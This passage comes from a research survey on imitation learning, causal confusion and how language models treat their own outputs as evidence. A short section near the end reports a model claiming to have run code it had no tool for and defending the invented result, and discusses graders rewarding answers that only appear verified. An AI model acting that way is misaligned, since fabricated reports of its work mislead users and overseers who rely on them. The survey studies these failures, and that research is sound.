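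Kaur and colleagues found that the same solutions made students worse when the students reasoned at length during training. But the informed teachers discouraged words of doubt in both settings, including the one where students improved. Relaxing the training pressure on those words also barely changed how often students used them. Using fewer words of doubt may contribute to the damage, but it can't fully explain it. Kaur and colleagues also leave the cause open.

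### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

An informed teacher can also fail by having no effect at all. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove this for a teacher that sees the student's complete attempt, including the part that comes after the token it is judging. Write H for what the student has seen and written so far, U for everything the teacher sees, and q(a | H, U) for the teacher's probability of the next token a. In the version of training they analyse, the best the student can do is to match the teacher's average over everything U might be:

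q̄(a | H) = E[q(a | H, U) | H]

Any advice that depends on U in a way the student can't predict from H disappears in this average.

Their example is a task in which the student writes T binary digits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher looks up the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own string by this rule, it would succeed every time. But the last digit is unrelated to the digits before it, so at each position the teacher recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already chooses them equally often, so training doesn't change it.

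The student could have solved the task without any hidden information by repeating its first digit. The teacher's perfect score doesn't show that it relies on a method the student can't use. Feng and colleagues also prove that the student improves, at least at first, if the teacher's average advice favours tokens that raise the student's chance of success when the student itself writes the rest.

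They used this result to design a teacher that learns to correct failed attempts while staying close to what the student would write. Qwen3-1.7B trained with this teacher averaged 48.4% on three competitions, compared with 42.8% after ordinary self-distillation and 38.6% before training. A model more than twice as large improved by less than one point over its score before training, in a single run. Ordinary self-distillation helped Qwen3-1.7B here but harmed it in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, which used a different loss function. Robert and Qader warn that on a 30-problem competition, changing only the random seed can move a score by as much as 15 points, so these comparisons need many attempts and repeated training runs.

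Robert and Qader draw a rule from robotics that fits most of these cases: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes in use. In one driving system, the teacher saw an exact map of the surrounding traffic, while the student had only a camera but could recover the layout from the image. By this rule, privileged information is safe for the silent car with three cameras but not for the car without a side camera.

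Agents with tools may often pass, because they can look things up. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model, the teacher, the tool calls that a stronger agent had made on the same task, but not the reasoning behind them. In a customer-service task, for example, the calls might show the agent finding a customer's account from an email address and then retrieving an order. The student doesn't see these calls, but it can look up the same information. With Qwen3-8B, two methods of this kind outperformed the usual sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on customer service and travel planning, even when the usual sequence had access to the stronger agent's reasoning. They found that transfer became harder when the extra information moved the teacher's behaviour far from the student's. Both methods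 also rewarded success at the task, so the gains don't come only from copying an informed teacher.

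## Causal confusion: wrong cues or unfamiliar situations?

An imitator can fail even when it has all the information the demonstrator had. The records then contain the real reason for each action, but they may also contain other inputs that predict the action nearly as well. *Causal confusion* occurs when the model relies on one of those inputs instead. It can resemble self-delusion, since both can make an agent repeat an action that isn't working. But self-delusion comes from hidden context and can occur even when the model fits the records perfectly. Better data or training might correct causal confusion, because the right input was available to the model.

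### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the first model can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. When this model drives, the light stays off until the model itself brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second model has less information, but because it can't see the light, it has to learn to brake based on what is on the road.

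The expert's previous action affects what the model sees and usually resembles the expert's next action. The brake light therefore predicts braking without causing it. This link holds only while the expert is driving. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the expert drives in those too.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some models received the previous action as an input, shown in the games as a small number drawn on the screen. Others received either random noise in its place or the original picture. The models given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the other models did but played worse.

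They also cite another team's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving data better than one without them. When it controlled the car, however, it drove only about half as far as the other model and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

### Searching for the right inputs

If a model has n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs that the expert might have used. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to imitate the expert with any of these sets:

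action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Training uses a new random G each time. Afterwards, every G gives a different policy without further training.

Choosing among these policies requires new information. In one version of the method, the agent tries policies with different G's and records the total reward from each attempt. In the other, an expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. To avoid testing every G, the method estimates how much each input helps or hurts performance and tries promising combinations more often.

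On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the inputs the expert had used. In two of the three Atari games, the method matched a model that had never seen the extra number. Expert answers helped in the control tasks but not in the games. The method needs inputs that each stand for one thing. Mixing the inputs of one control task lowered its reward from −140 to −165 with expert answers, and from −137 to −145 with trial episodes. The candidate policies come from the records, but choosing one still requires the agent or an expert to interact.

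### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study the most common form of the problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and pulling away when it turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the driver pulls away. If the model drives by the same rule, it never pulls away. They call this the *copycat problem*, and expect it when consecutive actions are similar and the model can work out the last action from what it sees, often from just two successive camera frames.

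They looked for copycats among imitators of six simulated robots. The imitators saw joint positions but not speeds. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. In every task, the network's error was 3 to 38 times smaller on the imitator's actions than on the expert's. More predictable imitators tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

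The same experiments show that more information doesn't always make imitators worse. In five of the six tasks, imitators given two observations earned a higher reward than those given one. But the added history helped much less than it could have. For the walking robot Walker2d, it raised the reward from 363 to 592, while the expert earned 2,428.

Wen and colleagues discourage copying by training a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and training the imitator to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the imitator has no incentive to discard information that the two actions share. When they also limited how much information the representation can carry, the reward rose to 1,296 on Walker2d and from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. A version without the limit predicted Hopper's recorded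 actions about ten times less accurately than ordinary cloning, yet earned more than twice the reward. By 2020, the method had not significantly improved results with camera images.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a related *inertia problem* in driving models tested in a realistic simulator. A car that is stationary in one frame of the recordings is nearly always stationary in the next, so the model links low speed with not accelerating. As a result, it stops too often and has trouble starting again. The model needs the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so the researchers couldn't hide it. Instead, they trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed as well, so that it would pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights.

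Adding more recordings helped less and less, and could even make the model drive worse in an unfamiliar town. Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving is repetitive, so extra hours add mostly similar examples. The demonstrator was a program with information about the scene that the model didn't have, which may have contributed to some of the errors.

### The case for covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal explanation in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They attribute the problem to covariate shift, which feedback makes worse. If a car brakes once by mistake, its next input includes "brake" as the previous action, which makes it more likely to brake again. Soon it is stationary at a green light, a situation the expert was never in.

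They point out that the inputs in de Haan and colleagues' experiments include everything that affected both the situation and the expert's action, so there is no hidden confounder. Given unlimited records covering every situation, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the right action in each one, with or without the brake light. On this view, a model relies on the wrong input because it has too few records or isn't flexible enough. They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data.

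On this account, extra inputs can hurt because the more variables a model observes, such as its speed or its earlier commands, the more thinly the recordings cover their combinations (*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2023).

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and collecting more records is enough.
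- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the model can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the model will reach. A simulator can then show which situations the model reaches, and training can give more weight to the records of those situations. The expert doesn't have to answer further questions.
- In the hard regime, the model can't represent the policy and also reaches situations that are missing from the records. It needs an expert who responds to what it does.

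They argue that the usual test tasks are easy. With 25 demonstrations and thorough training, plain cloning nearly matched the expert in most of them. In MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found causal confusion, adding the previous action as an input did no harm (the average reward was −105 with it and −108 without). On Walker2d, adding it lowered the average reward from 5,349 to 4,451, though results varied widely. Better training therefore removed the effect in MountainCar but perhaps not in Walker2d.

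### Why small errors can grow with the square of time

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations the expert visits. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers. A mistake at step t of an episode with T steps then spoils all the steps from t onwards. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

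ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.0001, a policy loses about half a step on average in an episode of 100 steps, but about 48 steps in an episode of 1,000. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would lose only 0.01 steps in the shorter episode and 0.1 in the longer one. Methods such as DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, can reduce the growth of the loss from T² to T if recovery is possible.

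Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning can often avoid the T² growth by itself. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the expert's policy is among those the model can represent, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step. Training must use the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a model for giving a recorded action a low probability. The gap between the expert's average reward and the clone's is then at most about

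R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and n is the number of demonstrations. If each step pays at most 1, R equals T and the gap grows only in proportion to T. If the whole episode pays at most 1, its length makes no difference.

The reason is that a longer demonstration gives a faulty policy more chances to contradict the expert. A policy that would go wrong in one episode out of ten is likely to contradict at least one of a few dozen demonstrations, however long the episodes are. As predicted, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes didn't widen the gap in Walker2d or in an Atari game once they had put rewards on a common scale. The T² growth can return if the model has separate parameters for each time step, or if the expert acts randomly and mistakes are too hard to recover from.

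This analysis helps explain the copycat, a model that repeats its last action. Copying is wrong in only a tiny share of frames, but every recording in which the traffic light changes includes at least one of them. A model that fits whole recordings therefore can't be a copycat, and one that still copies after training has failed to learn the moments of change. More data or better training should help, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. But if the recordings contain no changes, copying is never wrong in them, and more recordings of the same kind can't correct it.

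### Telling the two explanations apart

One useful test is to add more demonstrations of the same kind while leaving the misleading input visible. The failure should fade if it comes from a shortage of data, but persist if the demonstrations never separate the misleading input from the real reason for the action.

Another test is to change only the suspect input, for example by switching on the brake light when the road is empty. A model that then brakes is using the light. However, a lit brake light in a car that isn't braking is also an unfamiliar situation, so this result fits both explanations. A more informative test is to leave the unfamiliar situation as it is and block the suspect input's influence inside the model. If the model then acts correctly, unfamiliarity was not the whole problem.

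In 2026, researchers ran versions of both tests on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, π0.5, to put a named object into a named container. They tested it on a real robot with 50 object arrangements it had not seen in training. In separate trials, they made the gripper close on nothing. After ordinary training on 500 demonstrations, the robot still lifted its empty gripper in 82% of these trials. When they placed a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera, the robot went for it 68% of the time.

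They then varied the number of demonstrations. The table compares ordinary training with Perturbot, their own method, which changes the training data.

| Demonstrations | Tasks completed, ordinary (%) | Lifts after an empty grasp, ordinary (%) | Tasks completed, Perturbot (%) | Lifts after an empty grasp, Perturbot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30 | 86 | 48 | 46 |
| 250 | 36 | 84 | 66 | 34 |
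| 500 | 42 | 82 | 84 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 80 | 96 | 18 |

With eight times as many ordinary demonstrations, the robot completed more tasks but barely improved at detecting an empty grasp, so a simple shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The result doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, though, because the demonstrators always lifted after closing the gripper. An empty grasp was therefore both a case where the usual cue was misleading and a situation missing from the demonstrations.

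Liu and colleagues give two reasons why adding similar demonstrations doesn't help. Sometimes the cue and the real reason always indicate the same action, as when the object that fills the wrist camera's view is always the requested one. Editing the images can break this link while the recorded action stays correct. In other cases the demonstrator never makes a different choice, for example because they always lift the object after grasping it, so the records have to include new behaviour.

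The second test, which blocks an input's influence inside the model, gives clearer evidence that models rely on a wrong cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied six models in simulation and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models nearly always went to where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, three models still went to the location for the scene's original task. The other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

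In π0.5, an instruction can influence the arm by two routes. The part of the model that processes the image can use the instruction to locate the object, or the part that produces movements can use the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

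The model could therefore find some moved objects but often followed a remembered location instead. Unfamiliarity can't account for the 35 additional successes, because the scenes were the same in both conditions. It may account for many of the 136 attempts that still failed. In an earlier model, π0, blocking either route produced no successful reaches, so removing the wrong cue was not enough there. Zhang and colleagues then removed the direct route in π0.5 and strengthened the image route, without retraining the model. This raised the share of tasks completed with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

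### Remedies that depend on the cue

The separate parts of Perturbot show that such remedies can reduce one error while barely affecting another. Pasting distractors into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, cut reaches for a distractor from 68% to 36% but left lifts after an empty grasp almost unchanged, at 80%. Adding recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did, cut those lifts to 44% but reduced reaches for distractors only to 64%. Removing the wrist camera cut reaches for distractors to 12%, but it also lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 42% to 26%.

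A demonstrator's gaze can indicate which parts of an image matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained imitators to concentrate on the same parts of the screen. This improved on plain cloning by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% in versions that displayed the previous action. The method needs no eye tracking after training. It can steer a model away from a number in the corner of the screen, but the researchers say they didn't design it for the copycat problem, in which a model infers the previous action from movement between frames. The objects a player has to watch are often the ones whose movement reveals that action.

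Masking removes a misleading input completely, if the developer can identify it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do so without rewards or further questions to the expert. The method starts the demonstrations from randomly chosen states. It then hides an observed feature from the imitator if no part of the starting state is statistically linked both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert used, although it may leave some misleading ones visible. They tested the method on two simple control tasks. It requires control over how each demonstration begins, which a developer working from existing logs doesn't have.

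Some remedies do carry over from one model to another. Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, first train a robot model to produce movements from the position its arm should reach, without any images. They then add images through a narrow channel that learns to recover that position. This raised the success rates of four models by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points on tests with changes such as new camera angles, lighting and object layouts. But all four had the same kind of problem, in that they relied too much on incidental visual details.

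Applying a remedy to a different kind of cue is harder. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the known cases and conclude that each has needed its own fix or an expert who answers questions during training. They add a case in which a small network learns to correct a large robot model from the moments when a human operator takes over. The small network has to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. If it also receives the large model's action as input, it can cancel that action and try to learn the operator's whole behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems then have the same solutions, however much data there is.

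The fix is to hide the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, the complete system raised π0.5's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%. Hiding the action works because the small network can learn the correction from the camera images and the robot's position. The same fix would not solve the inertia problem, because a driving model needs its speed as an input.

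## Do language models treat their own outputs as evidence?

Everything a language model writes becomes part of its context, so its input always includes its own earlier actions, the kind of input that misled the copycat driver. Alignment researchers have proposed testing how a model uses this input by filling a prompt with examples of the model performing badly, then asking it to do the same kind of task again. A goal-directed agent should still do as well as it can, but a pure predictor should keep performing badly, because text with many mistakes usually goes on to contain more.

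A few mistakes can greatly change a predictor's forecast. Suppose 99% of authors are careful and get 1% of answers wrong, while the rest are careless and get half wrong. If an unknown author's first ten answers include two errors, the next answer has a 6% chance of being wrong. With three errors, the chance is 46%. These are good forecasts for an unknown author, but a model that gets its own next answer wrong as often as forecast will do worse than it could, since three errors in its context haven't reduced its ability.

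The hidden context here is the author's skill, whereas in the two-box game it was the prize's location. A sensible agent might also react to a bad record, for instance by checking its work more carefully, so the sign of a predictor is that its performance gets worse.

### A running total with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a controlled version of this test. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without writing out any reasoning. The prompt supplied all the facts and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

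The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, had at least one error. A constant error rate of 5% per turn would produce that result, but the models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

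A longer context could explain the decline in accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. When the history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they planted more errors. They use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

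Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of their context, including when that context is full of mistakes.

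The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which taught these models to reason, may have directed them towards correct answers and away from likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh, because the software deleted their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. The same models self-conditioned when the researchers switched reasoning off, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough to prevent it.

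Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers had them reason step by step and supplied matching reasoning for the earlier turns. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and it hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works because a running total sums up everything before it, and it doesn't work for tasks that depend on details from much earlier.

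Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). They acknowledge that mistaken steps are hard to identify in such tasks, so these figures are rough.

### One wrong number in the history

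In a follow-up, Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far, along with details such as the sum of two numbers. It made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps.

Serval then changed one count in the model's history, soon after step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high after another 16 to 20 steps. In another 20 runs, a reminder of the last correct count preceded every later message, and the model recovered within two steps every time.

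Continuing from the wrong count may be reasonable, since the previous count was a convenient record of the model's progress and had been right for about 100 steps. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong totals made the next addition less reliable, which is harder to justify. Serval's result shows that a model can depend heavily on a number it appears to have written, but it doesn't show that the model infers anything about the author's skill.

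Counting errors could also start without a planted mistake. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. An accurate reminder prevented this too. The model made counting errors in none of 20 runs with the reminder and in 15 of 20 without it.

### Is this self-delusion?

In the running-total task, the context contains every number the model needs, so the model has no reason to treat an earlier answer as evidence of information that the author had and the context lacks. If self-conditioning is a form of self-delusion, the model is mistaken about who is writing, not about the state of the world. A simpler possibility is that the model copies patterns in its context without inferring anything about the author or the world.

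An experiment could separate these explanations by asking a model to guess which of two boxes contains a prize. The prompt would then describe the same choice as the model's own guess, the result of a coin flip or the choice of someone who knew the answer. Finally, the model would give the probability that the prize is in each box, in a format that doesn't repeat the earlier wording.

- A model that reasons correctly would change its probabilities only when an informed person made the choice.
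- A self-deluded model would also change them after its own guess.
- A model that copies patterns would favour the box mentioned in the prompt even after a coin flip.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested part of this by separating the wording of an action from the feedback it received. The experiment placed six small models trained to follow instructions in a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as managing contacts and calendars. Gumaan inserted a faulty tool call and an error message into each model's history, then measured how this changed the probability that the model assigned to the same call.

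The table shows the average probability of the faulty call among four candidates, before and after the failed attempt appeared in the history. The last column shows how often the model's most likely output was an exact repeat.

| Model | Probability before (%) | Probability after (%) | Exact repeats after failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14 | 88 | 43 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12 | 75 | 41 |
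| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5 | 48 | 27 |

Before the failure, none of the models' most likely outputs matched the faulty call. To find out why the call became more likely after it failed, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. The call's wording alone accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message slightly increased repetition in the office tasks. It slightly reduced repetition when three of the models repaired Python programs, but not nearly enough to offset the effect of the wording.

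Replacing the faulty call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common when the models acted freely, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake.

These findings support copying over self-delusion as the explanation, since most of the effect disappeared when the wording was removed. But the description also omitted the exact arguments, so the model had less information about what it had tried. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models within a family showed a weaker effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about today's leading agents.

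Models also carry over mistakes from replies they didn't write. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models real conversations that included the original chatbots' replies. In one case, a user asked to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model introduced a bug by keeping a distance measure that suited only the old method. Without the previous reply in its context, it wrote correct code. Across many conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave equally good answers. Deleting the replies made the answers slightly worse in the main comparison, so the replies also contained useful information.

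### When the answer carries the model's name

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the proposed test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then invited it to reconsider. The second prompt either showed or hid the model's original answer, and either gave advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy or left the advice blank.

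Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it was shown its original answer, and in 32.5% when it wasn't. Seeing the answer should not have affected its confidence, because the answer added no information about the city in the question that the model didn't already have. But in trials without advice, the model never changed an answer it was shown, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average, compared with almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

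Simple copying doesn't fully explain this. In a control task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time but its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. The question was easy, though, and a model might copy more when it is uncertain.

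The model's attachment to its original answer disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another model. Copying doesn't easily explain this, since the answer was in the context either way. The effect resembles self-delusion because the model counted its own choice as extra evidence for that choice. But it differs from the version where a model mistakes its choices for those of an informed stranger, because an answer credited to another model didn't have the same effect.

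Chat training could explain in two ways why a model treats its own outputs as evidence. The model may have learned from well-informed writers that text in the assistant's turn is usually right, or it may have learned that assistants rarely contradict themselves. Testing models at different stages of training could show when the effect appears, but not which explanation is correct. To find that out, researchers would need to vary how much the writers of the training replies knew while keeping the replies equally consistent.

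GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, were also more likely to keep their own answers when they could see them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason, so that kind of training doesn't always remove the effect. But when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its original answer, it gave opposing advice too much weight, changing its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

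### Knowing what to do and doing something else

A model can also act badly when its stated beliefs are sound. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this by testing three sizes of Gemma 2, a model family from 2024, on slot machines described in text. When a machine had ten arms, the model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of them in 50 pulls, even when it reasoned first. The 9-billion and 27-billion models tried 65%. All three soon settled on the best arm they had found and stopped trying new ones.

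The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever was common in its context. The researchers gave the models histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly, regardless of its rewards. After many repetitions, the smallest model chose that arm 96% of the time and the largest 14%. The smallest model's behaviour resembles latching, but a random program, not the model, had produced the histories, and the test can't distinguish copying from a false belief about the arm. The largest model failed in a different way: it responded to rewards but explored too little.

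To test whether the largest model knew how to explore, Schmied and colleagues had it write out and apply a standard rule called *upper confidence bound*. This rule favours arms that have paid well or that the player has rarely tried. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

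Reinforcement learning partly corrected these habits. It raised the share of arms that the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points. When the repeated arm appeared up to ten times in the history, the model's tendency to choose it fell from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained high after many repetitions. A bonus for trying new arms raised the share tried from 50% to 70%.

Behaviour cloning on 32,000 games played by the upper confidence bound rule also worked, and the smallest model performed about as well as the rule. The rule chooses using only the recorded pulls and payouts, so its games meet Lee and colleagues' condition that the player's choices not depend on information missing from the records.

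Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar mismatch in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid, with the whole map visible. From the network's internal activity, the researchers estimated where the model represented itself as being. From its choices, they estimated how much it valued each situation. They then measured how much value its action lost compared with the best action under the estimated belief:

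R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

Here a is the action the model took, V(a) is the estimated value of the situation a leads to, and E is the average over the estimated belief. R is zero when the action fits the belief.

Across 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it reasoned. Reasoning didn't make the estimated belief more precise. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to move into it.

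The size of the improvement is uncertain. After the model reasoned, the method identified its exact location only 13.1% of the time in situations left out of the method's training data, and the estimated values predicted 45.2% of the model's actions. The researchers estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale.

Their experiment also shows that a model that reasons can still depend on what it has just written, even though the reasoning models in the running-total task ignored their old answers. When the researchers inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the inserted text. This dependence is useful when the reasoning is sound and harmful when it isn't.

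### Answering before the evidence is in

Some rewards make a model more likely to act without enough evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that work with images and text. In one task, a model lifts cups to find a hidden object and can guess at any time. Before each action, it writes down which answers are still possible. If two cups could still hide the object, it should lift another before answering.

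The researchers looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possible answers. Before further training, the models answered instead of waiting on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and task. Self-delusion can't explain these guesses, because the models had just written that the answer was uncertain.

Rewarding only correct final answers made performance worse on average with two standard reinforcement learning methods. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer backed by evidence, so training can reinforce guessing. In Schmied and colleagues' slot machine tasks, every pull gave its own reward, which may help explain why ordinary reinforcement learning worked better there.

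Sin and colleagues rewarded the agent according to what the evidence supports at each step. During training, a simulator calculates the probability of each possible answer from the agent's observations so far, using the intervention update that Ortega and colleagues recommend. The agent gets a higher reward for gathering evidence while several answers remain possible, and for answering once only one remains.

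After this training, when the evidence was insufficient and the models had listed several possibilities, they answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns. The share of episodes in which they answered with enough evidence rose on all three benchmarks, from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74%. The models mainly learned to act on their written beliefs, which did not become consistently more accurate.

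None of these studies shows how a model behaves after text prediction alone. Sinha and colleagues, Gumaan, and Kumaran and colleagues all used models with further training, and Sin and colleagues' starting models could already follow instructions and reason. The few-shot experiments with Chinchilla used a purely pretrained model but didn't measure how it weighed its own choices.

### Reporting results that never existed

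A model can also report an observation it never made. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce documented cases where a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, though it had no tool to do so. It sometimes defended the claim when a user questioned it.

Self-conditioning might explain why the model stood by its claim, but not why it made the claim. The habit of making such claims may come from the training text. People who write "I ran this and got 7" have usually run the code, but a model can learn to write the same report without running anything. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit if a grader rewards answers that only appear to have been checked. If the software deletes a model's earlier reasoning, the model can't look up how it reached an answer and may invent a plausible account, which could explain some of the defences.

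Each explanation suggests a different test. If the training text causes models to invent results, a purely pretrained model should invent them too. If the grader is the cause, invented results should become more common during reinforcement learning, and less common when the grader checks the tool log. If the cause is that the model's earlier reasoning is missing from the context, keeping it there should make the model's later explanations more accurate.

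## Can recorded rewards replace interaction? Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logs that include rewards. Its supporters argue that a learner can combine the good parts of many mediocre records and do better than any of the demonstrators.

Suppose one record shows a robot walking from a door to a junction and then into a dead end. Another shows a robot walking from the dead end to the junction and then to the exit. Neither record shows a route from the door to the exit, but the first part of one record and the last part of the other can be joined at the junction to make one.

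### Passing value backwards

Offline methods usually learn a *value function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following some policy. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, estimates these values for the best possible policy. It repeatedly applies the *Bellman update* to each recorded step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The right-hand side is the *target* that the network learns to match. In the robot example, the junction is valuable because the second record shows a path from it to the exit. The update passes that value back to the first robot's walk from the door to the junction, even though that walk ended badly.

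The update assumes that the agent will choose the best action next. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, it would therefore give a diamond opening its full value of 1, instead of the 1/4 that random players achieved with it.

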